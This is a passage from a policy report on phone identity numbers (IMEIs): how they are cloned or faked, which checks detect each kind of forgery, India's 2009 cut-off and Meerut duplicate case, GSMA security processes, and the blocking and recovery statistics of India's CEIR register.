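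A buyer can reduce the risk by looking up the IMEI before paying. The GSMA's slides listed nine countries with public lookup services in 2019, including the United States, Canada, Mexico and New Zealand. In the example, a lookup that covered the whole Device Registry would have shown the insurer's entry. The lookup would not help if the seller reported the phone stolen after the sale.

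## How IMEIs are cloned, altered and faked

A phone on a blocklist works again as soon as it sends an IMEI that is not on the list, so blocking is only as effective as the protections against changing the IMEI. Besides thieves, ITU mentions two groups who want to change IMEIs: makers of counterfeits, who want to hide where their phones come from, and people who want to use an imported phone without paying the duty that a national register enforces. Others run SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards and disguise the origin of calls to avoid charges between operators.

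The false number a forger needs depends on what the network checks. Almost any unlisted number gets past a blocklist, but an allowlist of individual phones forces the forger to copy an approved device's number. Tighter checks can therefore lead to more copying, which is the hardest kind of forgery to detect.

### Five false identities

In the crudest false identities, the phone sends no IMEI, a row of zeros, or a number that is too short or contains letters. Sometimes this happens because the manufacturer never obtained a TAC, but zeros can also be a sign that a phone's protection against tampering has worked. MAIT (2021), an association of Indian technology manufacturers, explained in a letter to India's telecommunications department that some phones revert to a factory default of zeros when someone tampers with them. Any network can then easily recognise and refuse the phone.

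Other forgers invent a 15-digit number whose first eight digits are not a TAC that any reporting body has issued. The check digit may still be correct.

A more careful forger starts with a genuine TAC and invents only the serial number. In the earlier example, a company made 300,000 phones under a TAC that covers a million, so a serial number chosen at random has a 70% chance of being unused. Otherwise, the forger has unknowingly copied a real phone's number.

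A cloned IMEI is a real phone's number that a forger has copied to one or more other phones. Every digit is correct, and the original phone may belong to an honest customer who doesn't know the copy exists.

Manufacturers and repairers can also create duplicates, through carelessness or to save money. GSMA's *TAC Allocation Training Modules 1 Programming Rules* (2024) tells manufacturers not to duplicate IMEIs or use one model's spare numbers for other models. A repairer may create duplicates by fitting several phones with circuit boards that contain the same number. These duplicates can arise without any theft, and the customer may have a receipt from an authorised shop.

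### Why the number can change

The factory writes an IMEI into every phone, and how easily someone can change it afterwards depends on the phone's design. If the number is in rewritable memory, software with enough control over the phone can replace it. A manufacturer can instead store the number in write-once memory and design the phone to run only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. A forger would then have to replace the chip or defeat the signature check.

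Fixing the IMEI in hardware works only if the phone's software is also signed. The software reads the IMEI and passes it to the radio, so a modified program could leave the stored number alone and send a different one. GSMA's *IMEI Security Technical Design Principles* (2016) therefore asks manufacturers to protect the whole path from the memory to the network connection.

Many early weaknesses were deliberate. According to the same document, some phones had back doors that let service staff change the phone's identity easily, and outsiders discovered and exploited them. ITU also warns that if a manufacturer can still program IMEIs after a phone leaves the factory, the tools and security keys for doing so may leak. In some phones, users could change the IMEI through the phone's menu.

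The rules were slow to restrict IMEI changes. According to GSMA's *IMEI Security Weakness Reporting and Correction Process* (2016), the GSM specifications changed in November 1999 so that, from June 2002, nobody outside the original manufacturer's control should be able to change an IMEI. GSM service had by then been on sale for about a decade. ETSI's current wording is stricter and forbids any change after final production. But some repaired phones must get a new IMEI, so some repairers still need a way to obtain parts with new numbers or write new numbers onto parts. Manufacturers can limit that ability to a few secure workshops or give it to thousands of service centres, and each additional centre increases the risk of a leak.

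### What each check can catch

An operator or government has four main ways to test an IMEI without seeing the phone. It can verify the format and check digit, look for the TAC on the list of issued codes, look for the full number on a list of individual devices, or search network records for signs that the number was in use in two places at once.

| False identity | Format and check digit | TAC on the issued list | Serial on a per-device list | One number in two places |
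|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or placeholder number | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught if several phones use it |
| Invented number, unissued range | Caught only if the check digit is wrong | Caught | Caught | Caught only if several phones use it |
| Invented serial, issued range | Caught only if the check digit is wrong | Missed | Caught, unless a real phone has that serial | Caught only if another phone uses it |
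| Copy of a real phone's number | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if both phones connect |
| Duplicate by a manufacturer or repairer | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Caught if both phones connect |

The check digit is even less useful than the table suggests. Phones don't send it to the network, so it can be checked only where somebody enters all 15 digits, such as at a customs office or on a website. A row of 15 zeros also passes the Luhn formula, because its total is zero, which is a multiple of ten. The software needs a separate rule to reject it.

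A per-device list is a large improvement because it catches most invented serials. India has begun to require the records that such a list would need. Its Department of Telecommunications requires IMEI registration for every phone made in the country, including those for export, and manufacturers must keep certificates for the numbers in case of an inspection. A per-device list could also expose a manufacturer that submits the same number twice, but not one that submits a number once and puts it in two phones.

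A copy of a real IMEI passes the first three checks because they examine only the number itself. Only a search for simultaneous use can reveal the copy. If a phone connects in Delhi at 10:00 and a phone with the same IMEI connects in Chennai, more than 1,700 kilometres away, at 10:05, there must be two phones. If they use different operators, neither operator can see the conflict in its own records, so somebody has to combine the data.

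Even a combined database misses a copy if the original is broken, switched off or in another country. A forger who copies numbers from discarded phones may never cause a conflict.

When a conflict appears, it does not show which phone is genuine. The phone recorded first may be the original, or the original may have sat unused for a year while the copy was in use. A mismatch between the phone and the model described in the TAC record would help, but ITU points out that altered phones are hard to detect when the new number comes from the same make and model. To identify the original, somebody usually has to inspect both phones and compare them with their boxes, receipts and factory records.

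Blocking every duplicate would therefore also block honest owners' phones, and ITU warns that these owners might complain or go to court. Even without a block, the owner of a genuine phone may struggle to sell it if somebody else has copied its number. India's public lookup service can report a number as "duplicate or already in use", and the Ministry of Communications' *Sanchar Saathi CEIR Dashboard* advises people not to buy a phone with that status.

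Duplicate IMEIs also make it harder for police to trace a suspect by phone. ITU gives the example of police intercepting an IMEI that 1,800 devices share. They would receive all 1,800 devices' communications and have to work out which were the suspect's.

### India's cut-off in 2009

In 2009, India applied the two simplest checks to its whole market. The telecommunications department had told operators in October 2008 to bar phones without a valid IMEI, but it postponed the deadline several times while a programme put genuine IMEIs into phones that lacked them. On 27 November 2009, it ordered operators to reject calls from phones with no IMEI, an IMEI of all zeros, or an IMEI missing from the latest GSMA database. The order took effect on 30 November, according to a government answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The government also banned imports of phones using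 the rival CDMA standard if they lacked the equivalent number or had zeros in its place.

The order targeted placeholders and unissued ranges. It could not catch an invented serial under a genuine TAC, or a copied number.

There seems to be no published count of the phones that lost service, so the direct effect is hard to judge. But a later answer in the Lok Sabha gives the number of reported cases in which more than 100 phones shared one IMEI.

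| Year | Reported cases of one IMEI on more than 100 phones |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 0 |
| 2010 | 145 |
| 2011 | 604 |
| 2012 | 569 |

If each case in 2012 involved a different IMEI, the total was at least 57,000 phones. The rise after 2009 is consistent with the order having led to more copying, since sellers and repairers could no longer use zeros and may have started putting the same valid numbers on many phones instead. But the figures are too weak to prove this. They count only reported cases, and the zero for 2009 may only mean that nobody was looking for shared numbers while many phones had no number at all.

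The government acknowledged in the same answer that it knew of no network system that could completely eliminate duplicate and non-genuine IMEIs, and it had set up a technical committee to look for one.

### The 13,557 phones in Meerut

The best-known Indian case began in September 2019, when a police sub-inspector in Meerut, Uttar Pradesh, had his Vivo phone repaired. The phone still showed an error afterwards, and he found that its IMEI no longer matched the one on the box, according to TechRadar's *Over 13,000 Vivo phones found to be using same IMEI number*.

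The manager of a Vivo service centre in Delhi told the city's cybercrime unit that the IMEI had not changed. The unit then asked the operator that had issued the officer's SIM for its records. After about five months, investigators concluded that more than 13,500 Vivo phones in several states were using the same IMEI as of 24 September 2019 (Zee Business, *Vivo found selling over 13,000 smartphones with same IMEI number, complaint filed*). Other reports put the exact number at 13,557.

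In June 2020, police announced that they had found over 13,000 mobile phones running on the same IMEI and registered a fraud case against the manufacturer and its service centre, according to Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020). A senior officer said that the duplication looked like negligence by the company and that criminals could take advantage of it.

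The details from Meerut fit a repair problem better than a factory one. The IMEI on the box of the officer's phone differed from the one on the phone itself, and Beebom's *Over 13,500 Vivo Phones Share the Same IMEI* also dates the change to the repair. Service centres across India may have installed replacement boards with the same default number and not given each phone its own, which could spread one number to thousands of phones without anyone forging it. Some commentators blamed the factory. In *Indian Police Find Same IMEI Used by 13,557 Handsets from Chinese Manufacturer*, Priezkalns wrote that Vivo had ignored India's rules, and that companies that identify devices by their technical characteristics had told him of repeated IMEI reuse by Chinese manufacturers. That may be true in general.

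It is also uncertain whether all 13,557 were Vivo phones. If investigators identified the brand from the operator's records of the IMEI, they would have seen a Vivo TAC regardless of which phone was sending it. In its reporting process, the GSMA warns that phones with a duplicate IMEI may come from a different manufacturer than the one that received the number. Some of the phones could have been counterfeits, or stolen phones of other brands.

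The outcome of the case is unclear. Vivo's representative in India received a formal notice, and police told reporters they might add to the initial charge of cheating. But neither the English-language nor the Hindi press seems to have reported a trial, a settlement or a technical explanation. The case shows that thousands of phones with the same IMEI can circulate in a national market without the operators stopping them. It came to light only because a policeman owned one of the phones and compared its IMEI with the one on its box.

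There have been larger claims than the one from Meerut. TechRadar mentions 18,000 phones with one IMEI in 2012, and more than 100,000 stolen phones with the same number in 2019. Priezkalns reports that police in Jabalpur claimed 100,000 devices across India had duplicate IMEIs. This may be the same claim as TechRadar's 2019 figure, which should be treated with caution because phones with duplicate IMEIs don't necessarily all share one number.

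### How common duplicates are

Individual cases don't show how common the problem is. ITU collected several estimates in 2020:

- The Russian operator Rostelecom found that about 10% of the devices on its network had an IMEI that was zero or duplicated.
- In Colombia, a 2016 analysis linked almost 13% of IMEIs to three or more telephone numbers within 30 days.
- Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, put the share at 10% to 25% on a typical network, and sometimes higher.
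- In Ghana, Vodafone claimed that at least half of the phones readily available on the market were cloned imitations.

These figures come from operators, a supplier and press reports, and measure different things. Rostelecom's figure combines duplicate IMEIs with placeholders, which are much easier to catch. Vodafone's figure covers imitation phones, some of which may have unique IMEIs. The company gave it while arguing against a proposed clearing house for calls between operators.

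Colombia's figure has the clearest definition, but ITU calls it potential duplication. A customer who tries three SIMs in one phone within a month looks the same in the data as three people whose phones share an IMEI. The count also excludes copied IMEIs that only two people use.

The percentage of IMEIs that are duplicated can greatly understate the share of phones affected. If 99 of 100 IMEIs are on one phone each and the last is on 100 phones, only 1% of the IMEIs are duplicated, but 100 of the 199 phones, about half, have a duplicated IMEI.

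Together, the estimates suggest that duplicates were common in several markets before 2020, but they aren't enough to calculate a global rate. The best evidence that a government can reduce duplicates also comes from Colombia, where ITU reports that they fell sharply after the country began controlling them in 2017. Fewer duplicates were then visible on the network, but it's unclear whether their users bought genuine phones or switched to numbers that drew less attention.

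### The GSMA's design principles

The GSMA has tried to prevent tampering through better phone design. Its nine principles, in a version dated August 2016, ask manufacturers to:

1. check that the software and data related to the IMEI are intact, including after an update
2. protect the components that hold or handle the number from unauthorised changes
3. tie the software to the hardware, so that copying one phone's data to another does not also copy its identity
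4. keep outsiders from reading or reaching the sensitive code and data
5. prevent a return to older software with known weaknesses
6. detect tampering and respond to it
7. follow sound software development practices
8. leave out hidden menus that give access to the IMEI
9. prevent the replacement of components that contain memory

These principles cover the main routes well. Tying software to hardware makes copying harder, and blocking older software keeps fixed weaknesses from returning. But the principles are guidance, and the attached form asks manufacturers only whether all their devices meet each one and, if not, when they will. Formal product tests don't add much, because 3GPP's test for IMEI security relies on the manufacturer's own declaration.

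The GSMA decided not to require a single technical method for preventing IMEI changes because it did not want to stifle innovation. ITU lists other arguments against a single method. Breaking it would expose every phone, manufacturers would struggle to agree on it, and the agreed version might be weaker than what the best companies already do. Standards have also required unchangeable IMEIs for years, but people still change them.

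Prescribing one design for every manufacturer could give all their phones the same weakness, which is a good reason to let each company choose its own. A regulator could do that and still require an independent laboratory to try to change a phone's IMEI before the phone goes on sale, instead of relying on manufacturers' own declarations. Neither testing nor declarations would affect counterfeiters, who, as ITU points out, have no commercial reason to invest in IMEI security.

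### Reporting a weakness

The GSMA also has a process for phones whose IMEI protection has already failed. An operator or other party that finds altered IMEIs on a particular model reports them to the GSMA in confidence. The GSMA considers the evidence and whether the weakness could be exploited on a commercial scale. If it accepts the report, it sends the manufacturer the evidence or a compromised phone.

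The manufacturer then has 42 days to respond, propose a remedy and give a date for it. It must also name any other models that use the same protection. The GSMA may ask an outside agent to test the repaired design. If the manufacturer doesn't answer or do what it promised, the GSMA tells its member operators, which may take proportionate action.

The process has large gaps. The declaration manufacturers sign is not legally binding. They don't have to fix a model that is out of production or will be within about three months, although people may use it for years afterwards. Even for current models, the stated aim is to improve phones the company has yet to make, so a successful report may do nothing for those already sold.

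The rules on evidence matter most for cases like Meerut. If an operator sees many subscribers using one IMEI but has no altered phone or tampering tool to show, the GSMA treats this as "symptomatic evidence". It passes the report to the manufacturer, which does not have to investigate. This is reasonable, because the phones may not be the manufacturer's own. But it means that when the only network check that can reveal copied IMEIs finds one, nobody has to look for the cause. Police in Meerut had one of the phones, so they could have supplied the physical evidence the process requires.

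The GSMA credits its initiatives with improving device security, but outsiders can't easily test that claim. The GSMA shares statistics from the process only with selected third parties, in confidence, and the statistics exclude responses to reports based on symptomatic evidence. In 2018, participants in an ITU council meeting noted that the GSMA knew implementation was patchy.

### Replacing the stated number with a proof

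A different remedy would be attestation, which makes the phone prove its identity. ITU outlines how this could work. The factory puts a secret key in each phone and records the IMEI alongside a certificate for that key. When the phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The phone signs the number with its key, and the network uses the certificate to check that the signature comes from the phone that received that IMEI at the factory. A phone with a copied IMEI fails this check because it does not have the original phone's key.

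When two phones use the same IMEI at once, a network can tell that they share a number but not which phone is genuine. Attestation, in which a phone proves that its IMEI is its own, would also identify the genuine one. In 2020, however, the ITU described it as a suggestion that nobody had yet implemented for network access. The obstacle is the huge number of phones already in use that can't produce such a proof. Refusing them all would disconnect many honest customers, but if networks exempted older models, forgers would copy those models' numbers.

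A chip registry could avoid this transition by requiring keys from the first registered chip onwards. It would also need keys more than a phone registry does, because copied serial numbers would be harder to detect. A per-device list would expose an invented serial number, but not one copied from a genuine chip onto relabelled AI hardware. A phone and its copy may eventually both connect to the same network, which could reveal the duplicate. Chips in separate data centres do not have to report to a common network, so a duplicate may never be noticed unless the registry requires regular checks.

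### Laws against tampering

Governments can use criminal law against workshops and sellers that technical rules don't cover. The GSMA wrote in 2016 that websites and shops openly advertised IMEI changes in countries where this was legal, and that developers of such attacks were working in the United States, Israel, India and Eastern Europe.

The United Kingdom's Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002 makes it an offence, in some circumstances, to change a phone's IMEI or possess equipment that can do so, according to the encyclopedia article *International Mobile Equipment Identity*. Making possession an offence helps when police find the equipment in a workshop but cannot prove which phones it altered. But legitimate repairers can use similar equipment, so the law has to depend on circumstances. In the United States, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill in 2012 to outlaw IMEI changes,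 but Congress did not pass it.

India announced in 2017 that tampering with IMEIs was a punishable offence, and its Telecommunications Act 2023 now prohibits it. Offenders face up to three years in prison, a fine of up to five million rupees, or both, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). People who help or promote the offence face the same penalties. Police can arrest a suspect without a warrant, and the accused has no automatic right to bail.

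It is difficult to tell whether either law has reduced tampering. That would require prosecution figures and comparable measurements of altered phones before and after each law. A fall in duplicate IMEIs could also result from better phone design, and a rise in prosecutions could mean more tampering or more police attention.

The evidence from India is limited, but it shows that the law has not ended the practice. In December 2025, a Ministry of Communications press release still described single IMEIs in use on several devices in different places at once, which made it hard to act against those numbers. On 31 August 2026, Mathrubhumi reported another official warning, which also covered modems and SIM boxes with configurable IMEIs. A manufacturer that sells a changeable identity as a feature has no reason to follow the GSMA's design principles, so these devices are a clearer target for criminal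 law than a phone whose owner may not know that its IMEI is false.

Enforcement against phones already in use is harder. In its 2021 letter, MAIT recommended that India block no more than 500 tampered phones a day nationwide, because people depend on their phones for their livelihoods. At that rate, blocking the phones in the Meerut case alone would have taken 28 days. MAIT also noted that owners of some older phones would have to take them to an authorised service centre to restore the protection.

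## India's central register: blocking, tracing and recovery

India's Central Equipment Identity Register (CEIR) connects the country's mobile operators to one database, so a phone reported lost or stolen should lose service on every Indian network. The public uses it through Sanchar Saathi, a website and app run by the Department of Telecommunications. The department publishes running totals of the phones it has blocked, traced and recovered, which give some idea of what happens to a phone after it is blocked.

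### From pilot to national system

India's telecommunications policy of 2012 called for a national registry of mobile phones to deal with theft and reprogramming. The Department of Telecommunications' *Implementation of Central Equipment Identity Register (CEIR)* (2018) contains the two memoranda that set up the project. The first, from July 2017, gave the state-owned operator BSNL six months to run a pilot in Maharashtra. The second, from January 2018, moved the work to C-DOT, the department's research centre, and set a target of 31 March for a pilot with all the state's operators.

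The pilot opened in Mumbai in September 2019, about a year and a half late. Delhi followed on 30 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Ravi Shankar Prasad launches CEIR* (2019). The register launched nationally on 16 May 2023, nearly six years after the first memorandum.

The 2017 plan went beyond a shared blocklist. The CEIR was supposed to hold a record of every device on Indian networks, with its status and the reason for it, and to identify IMEIs that were empty, duplicated or missing from the GSMA's list. The department also wanted the CEIR to help police intercept a particular phone's communications, which is difficult when many phones share an IMEI.

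The plan required the CEIR to let existing customers keep their service, including those whose phones had duplicate IMEIs, but to prevent any more such phones from joining the networks. The department had apparently concluded that too many people owned these phones to cut them all off.

### One lost phone, step by step

According to the CEIR user manual, the owner of a lost phone should first file a police complaint and get a replacement SIM with the old number, because the system will send a one-time code to that number. The owner then fills in an online form with the phone's details and attaches the complaint, proof of identity and, optionally, a purchase invoice. The owner receives an 18-digit request number, which they will need to lift the block later.

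The CEIR passes the request to all operators, and they block the IMEI. If other customers already have phones with the same IMEI, their mobile numbers go on an "override list" and they keep their service. A single operator can make such exceptions on its own network, but India makes them nationally. According to the manual, which quotes subscriber figures from August 2022, many cloned devices were active at the time. The override list protects both honest owners whose IMEI somebody has copied and people who use the cloned phones.

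Suppose somebody buys a lost phone at a market stall and inserts a SIM. The network verifies the SIM before it requests the phone's IMEI, so it has already identified the SIM's account holder by the time it refuses the phone. The CEIR records the account holder's details and shares them with the police.

According to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July* (2026), the department now sends the owner a "traceability report" by text message and email, with the name of the police station handling the case. It sends the police the details of the SIM and any alternative telephone numbers for its user.

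Police officers then try to recover the phone themselves. Hyderabad Mail reports that officers in Telangana contact the phone's current user and ask for it back. If a user in another state doesn't return it, they issue a formal notice under the code of criminal procedure. They also sort cases by difficulty. The user may have bought the phone without knowing its history. *Thane Police Recover 180 Missing Mobile Phones Worth ₹19.59 Lakh* (Sayyed, 2026) reports that the phones police recovered in Thane, near Mumbai, had been resold outside the city and in neighbouring states.

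Once the woman in Pune has her phone back, she enters the request number on the website, gives a reason for unblocking and confirms with another one-time code. The phone works again after the operators process the request. The department advises owners to factory-reset a recovered phone in case somebody has installed malware on it.

An Indian owner can therefore lift a block herself, which the GSMA's international Device Registry does not allow. But if the police entered the block through one of their own systems, such as Delhi's ZIPNET, she can't check the status of the request on the CEIR website.

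The service is free, but some owners allege that police made them pay. ETV Bharat's *మీ మొబైల్ పోయిందా?* (2026), a report in Telugu, gives accounts from two unnamed owners. A businessman said that a constable called him to the station and told him the buyer of his 55,000-rupee phone wanted money for it. He said he paid 2,000 rupees. A woman from Warangal with a 20,000-rupee phone said that station staff made her pay between 1,000 and 1,500 rupees for a courier from Hyderabad. The report includes no response from the police, and nobody seems to have measured how common such payments are. Officers have an opportunity to demand money, though, because owners need an officer to get their phones back and would gladly pay a small part of the phone's price.

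### What "traced" means

According to the Sanchar Saathi website, when anyone tries to use a blocked phone, "its traceability is generated". A traced phone is therefore one whose IMEI has appeared on an Indian network with a SIM after the block, causing the CEIR to produce a traceability report. A trace does not mean that anyone has located the phone, spoken to the person who has it or confirmed that it is the right one. Police figures show this distinction more clearly than the national dashboard does. Telangana Today's 2023 count of the state's results lists 25,598 "traceability reports received" separately from the 10,018 phones that police had handed over.

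A report can also point to the wrong phone. The network identifies a phone only by its IMEI, so if somebody copies a blocked phone's IMEI to another phone, the second phone will trigger a report when it connects. The police discover the mistake only when they inspect the phone.

### From blocked to returned

The latest full set of dashboard figures appears in ETV Bharat's *Sanchar Saathi Portal Crosses 30 Crore Visits* (2026), published on 5 October. By then, operators had blocked 6.096 million phones, the CEIR had traced 3.785 million of them, and police had recovered over 1.4 million. Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the same recovery figure, "more than 14 lakh" (1.4 million), in a radio address on 29 November, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helped recover over 14 lakh lost phones* (2026). He did not give new totals for phones blocked or traced.

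In the October figures, about 62% of blocked phones were traced, and police returned about 37% of those. Out of every 100 blocked phones, about 38 never reappeared on an Indian network, 39 reappeared but were not returned to their owners, and 23 were returned.

The earlier totals below show how these shares have changed. The first row comes from Chakraborty's *Govt portal pins 285,000 missing mobile phones, but only 20,771 recovered* (2023), the second from Rediff's *Blocked, Traced, Recovered* (2025), and the third from *Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), published by the government's PIB.

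| Date | Blocked | Traced | Returned | Traced, of blocked | Returned, of traced | Returned, of blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 680,000 | 285,000 | 20,771 | 42% | 7% | 3% |
| About May 2025 | 3.1 million | 1.9 million | 422,000 | 61% | 22% | 14% |
| December 2025 | 4.2 million | 2.6 million | 723,000 | 62% | 28% | 17% |
| October 2026 | 6.096 million | 3.785 million | 1.4 million | 62% | 37% | 23% |

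The date in the second row is an estimate. Rediff says its figures run from May 2023 "to 2024", but that can't be right. Voice&Data's *Sanchar Saathi reports over 4.7 lakh phone recoveries in 2025* gives 65,581 recoveries for 2023, about 230,000 for 2024 and a separate figure for each month of 2025. The running total was about 296,000 at the end of 2024 and passed 422,000 in May 2025.

The share of blocked phones that the CEIR traces has hardly changed since then. Nearly all the improvement has been in recovering phones after they are traced, which depends on the police. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the CEIR traced about 1.2 million more phones and police returned about 680,000, or 57 for every 100 newly traced. Some of the returned phones had probably been traced before this period, so the recovery rate for newly traced phones may be lower, but it is likely well above the 37%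 calculated from the running totals.

The number of phones police returned each month also rose, from 25,799 in April 2025 to 77,692 in July 2026, the first month above 75,000. The ministry credits closer cooperation between the department, the operators and the police. *Sanchar Saathi sets new national record* (2025), published in the pro-government weekly Organiser, adds that the department trained local officers to interpret the alerts. These explanations are plausible, but they come from the people who run the system. Police also had more phones to recover, because the number traced kept growing.

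### The phones that did not come back

About 2.3 million blocked phones had never been traced by October 2026. Several things may have happened to them:

- The phone is broken, at the bottom of a river or in a drawer.
- Somebody dismantled it for parts.
- Somebody took it abroad, where Indian blocks may not apply.
- Its user connects only by Wi-Fi, which does not involve the mobile network.
- Somebody changed its IMEI.
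- The owner reported only one of its two IMEIs, and the user's SIM is in the other slot.

The dashboard doesn't distinguish a phone lying in a river from one that has been given a new IMEI. The difference matters for judging the block, because changing the IMEI defeats it, while a phone lost in a river isn't evidence either way. Modi said in his address that nobody can use a phone after it is blocked, even with a new SIM. The Sanchar Saathi website makes the narrower claim that the phone cannot be used in India.

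Another 2.4 million phones were traced but had not been returned. Some SIMs may be registered under a false name, so the report doesn't lead police to the user. Some users refuse to give the phone up or live far away, and some cases are still waiting for an officer. Some phones may already be with the police. In Kerala, police had traced 46,357 phones and returned about 17,000, according to Mathrubhumi, and were asking claimants to contact their stations to complete the formalities. Owners who have bought a new phone may not bother.

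The chance of recovery probably also depends on how long a phone has been missing. When police in Meerut returned 221 phones in November 2026, most had been missing for only two or three months, according to ETV Bharat's *मेरठ पुलिस की बड़ी कामयाबी* (2026). Older cases may rarely be solved, or police may have chosen to work on the newest reports.

### Differences between states

Rediff also gives figures for individual states, which appear to date from the same period as its national totals and so are older than the October dashboard.

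| State or territory | Traced | Returned | Returned, of traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 460,000 | 8,951 | 2% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 110,000 | 27,537 | 25% |
| Tamil Nadu | 77,564 | 25,852 | 33% |
| Andhra Pradesh | 67,454 | 24,198 | 36% |
| Gujarat | 56,589 | 21,211 | 37% |
| Karnataka | 200,000 | 78,507 | 39% |
| Rajasthan | 65,368 | 26,498 | 41% |
| Telangana | 180,000 | 78,842 | 44% |

Police in Delhi returned a far smaller share of traced phones than police in the rest of India. Delhi had about a quarter of the country's traced phones but 2% of the returned ones. Without Delhi, the national return rate would have been 29% instead of 22%.

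How Delhi's phones get onto the blocklist may explain part of this. At the launch in 2019, Delhi's lieutenant governor asked the minister to connect the CEIR to ZIPNET, the police network, according to GS Times' *Govt. launches Central Equipment Identity Register for tracing Stolen Mobiles in Delhi*. According to the user manual, blocks can now come from ZIPNET. If every police report of a missing phone leads to a block, the list will include many phones whose owners only wanted a document for their insurer and have no interest in following up. Delhi's police may also return phones without recording it in the CEIR, or the phones may leave the city. The published figures don't show which of these matters most.

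Elsewhere, organisation seems to help. Telangana's criminal investigation department runs its use of the CEIR, which covers all 780 of the state's police stations, according to The Statesman's *Telangana Tops in Recovering 1.24 Lakh Lost Mobile Phones*. By late April 2026 the state had returned 124,850 phones, about 44% of those it had traced and 26% of those it had blocked. Organiser reports that Telangana, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh have police units that only respond to Sanchar Saathi alerts. Consistent with such units helping, Telangana and Karnataka have two of the three highest return rates in the table. But Uttar Pradesh has the second-lowest, which is evidence against this unless its units were set up too late to affect these figures.

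Distance is a further obstacle. Of 300 phones recovered by police in Kalaburagi, 230 were in the same state, Karnataka, including 158 within the city limits, according to IBC World News' *Police Recover 300 Missing Phones Worth ₹60 Lakh*. The other 70 were in five other states. This pattern may reflect where the phones went, or which ones were easiest to collect. Police in Amritsar, in the north-west, recovered 1,210 phones in 20 months, and had to work with forces as far away as Tamil Nadu, about 2,000 kilometres to the south, according to Hindustan Times' *Amritsar police trace, return 1,210 missing phones*.

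These police forces are all in one country and can use the same criminal procedure. A diverted AI chip would usually be in a country whose police had no reason to help recover it, so a registry that detected most diverted chips might still lead to very few recoveries.

### Why the totals say little about theft

None of the CEIR's figures measures how many phones are stolen. A rise in blocked phones could mean more theft or wider awareness of the website. Wider awareness probably explains most of the growth since 2023, because the CEIR was new to most of the country and the government has advertised it heavily.

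The totals also combine stolen phones with lost ones, and the lost ones may well be the majority. Chakraborty cites a government estimate that thieves took about 50,000 phones a month in India, while operators blocked about 140,000 a month between July 2023 and October 2026. The gap is wider in Delhi. The lieutenant governor spoke in 2019 of about 40,000 theft cases a year, and at that rate it would take 19 years to reach the 770,000 blocked phones that Rediff reports for the city. The theft estimates may be too low, because police sometimes record a theft as a loss and many victims never report the theft. Even so, a large part of the CEIR's work seems to be dealing with lost phones.

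The number of traced phones suggests, if anything, that blocking does not make stolen phones worthless. Somebody put a SIM in each traced phone, and often that person had paid for it. If the buyer loses the money when the police call, the thief has little reason to stop. Blocking could still reduce theft over time by making buyers more careful, but showing this would require theft figures from before and after the launch, preferably compared with figures from places that had no register.

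The benefit to victims is more certain. More than a million people have recovered their phones, and most probably could not have found them without the CEIR.

### Registration before sale

India uses the CEIR to block phones after a problem arises, but it also tries to control which IMEIs enter the market. A September 2022 amendment to its rules on IMEI tampering requires manufacturers to register the IMEI of every phone they make in India before its first sale, and importers to obtain a certificate for each IMEI before bringing the phone into the country. The department took over this work from a private body, the Mobile Standards Alliance of India, and runs it through a system called Indian Counterfeited Device Restriction.

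Registration gives India a list of individual devices, which the GSMA lacks. The list can expose most invented serial numbers but not copied ones, and it doesn't include smuggled phones. Other countries go further and refuse service to phones that are not on such a list.

New rules of 22 October 2025 added two duties, according to Conventus Law's *Strengthening The Telecom Space In India*. Manufacturers may no longer give a new phone an IMEI that is already in use on an Indian network, whether they make the phone in India or import it. Anyone who trades in used phones must first pay a fee to check the IMEI against a government database of tampered and restricted numbers. The government can also suspend an identifier without notice if it considers this necessary in the public interest.

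The first duty may have the side effect of letting counterfeit phones keep numbers meant for genuine ones. If a forger invents a serial number under a genuine TAC and the forged phone connects before the manufacturer has used that number, the number is "already in use" and the manufacturer has to skip it. The manufacturer can do that only if the government tells it which numbers are taken.

The second duty makes an IMEI check compulsory when a used phone is sold. Buyers could already look up an IMEI by text message, app or website, but they did not have to. A dealer who must check, and who risks a penalty for selling a listed phone, has a stronger reason to refuse one. The check still misses phones sold before the owner reports the theft, and it will be hard to enforce between strangers who meet through an online advertisement.

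There seem to be no published data on how many dealers carry out the check, how many phones it has stopped or whether anyone has been punished for ignoring it. Recoveries reached a record in July 2026, nine months after the rules, which suggests that many missing phones were still reaching new users. This is weak evidence about dealers, because some of those users had probably bought their phones before the rules and others may have found or stolen them.

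### The order to preinstall the app

The most public dispute about the system concerned its app, Sanchar Saathi. On 28 November 2025, the department directed manufacturers and importers to put the app on phones for the Indian market and to make sure that its functions were not disabled or restricted. Many people took this to mean that users would be unable to remove it.

Opposition politicians and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected that a compulsory government app on every new phone could become a tool for surveillance. Even if the app was harmless at first, a later update could give it new powers, and users would have no practical way to refuse.

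The government replied on 2 December with PIB's paper, which describes the app as "fully voluntary". According to the paper, the app does nothing until the user registers, and the user can delete it at any time. The paper also states that the app collects only minimal personal data, which the government shares only with law enforcement when the law requires it. The reply answered the fear that users could not remove the app, although it was hard to reconcile with the direction's wording. It did less to answer the concern about later updates, because a promise about how the app works today does not bind a future government.

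On 3 December, five days after the direction, the communications ministry announced that preinstallation would not be mandatory. It said the reason was the app's growing popularity and did not concede that the critics were right.

Blocking and tracing never depended on the app, because operators do both in their own networks and owners can file reports on the website. An app on every phone would have made reporting easier and brought in more fraud complaints. The CEIR itself raises a separate privacy question, since it gives police the name registered to any SIM that appears in a blocked phone, whether or not that person has installed the app.

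The system still grew after the government dropped the requirement. The app had about 14 million downloads at the time and nearly 30 million a year later, and monthly recoveries rose from 59,766 in December 2025 to 77,692 in July 2026.

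## National registers that admit only approved phones

India registers new phones before their first sale, but a phone missing from its list can still connect to a network. Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh have set out to block phones missing from theirs. These allowlists are aimed mainly at smuggling, counterfeits and unpaid duty, and they affect every phone owner in each country.

### How a phone gets onto the list

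The regulator first chooses a cut-off date. Operators hand over records of the IMEIs on their networks, so phones already in use by that date go onto the list without their owners doing anything. Phones that arrive later need approval.

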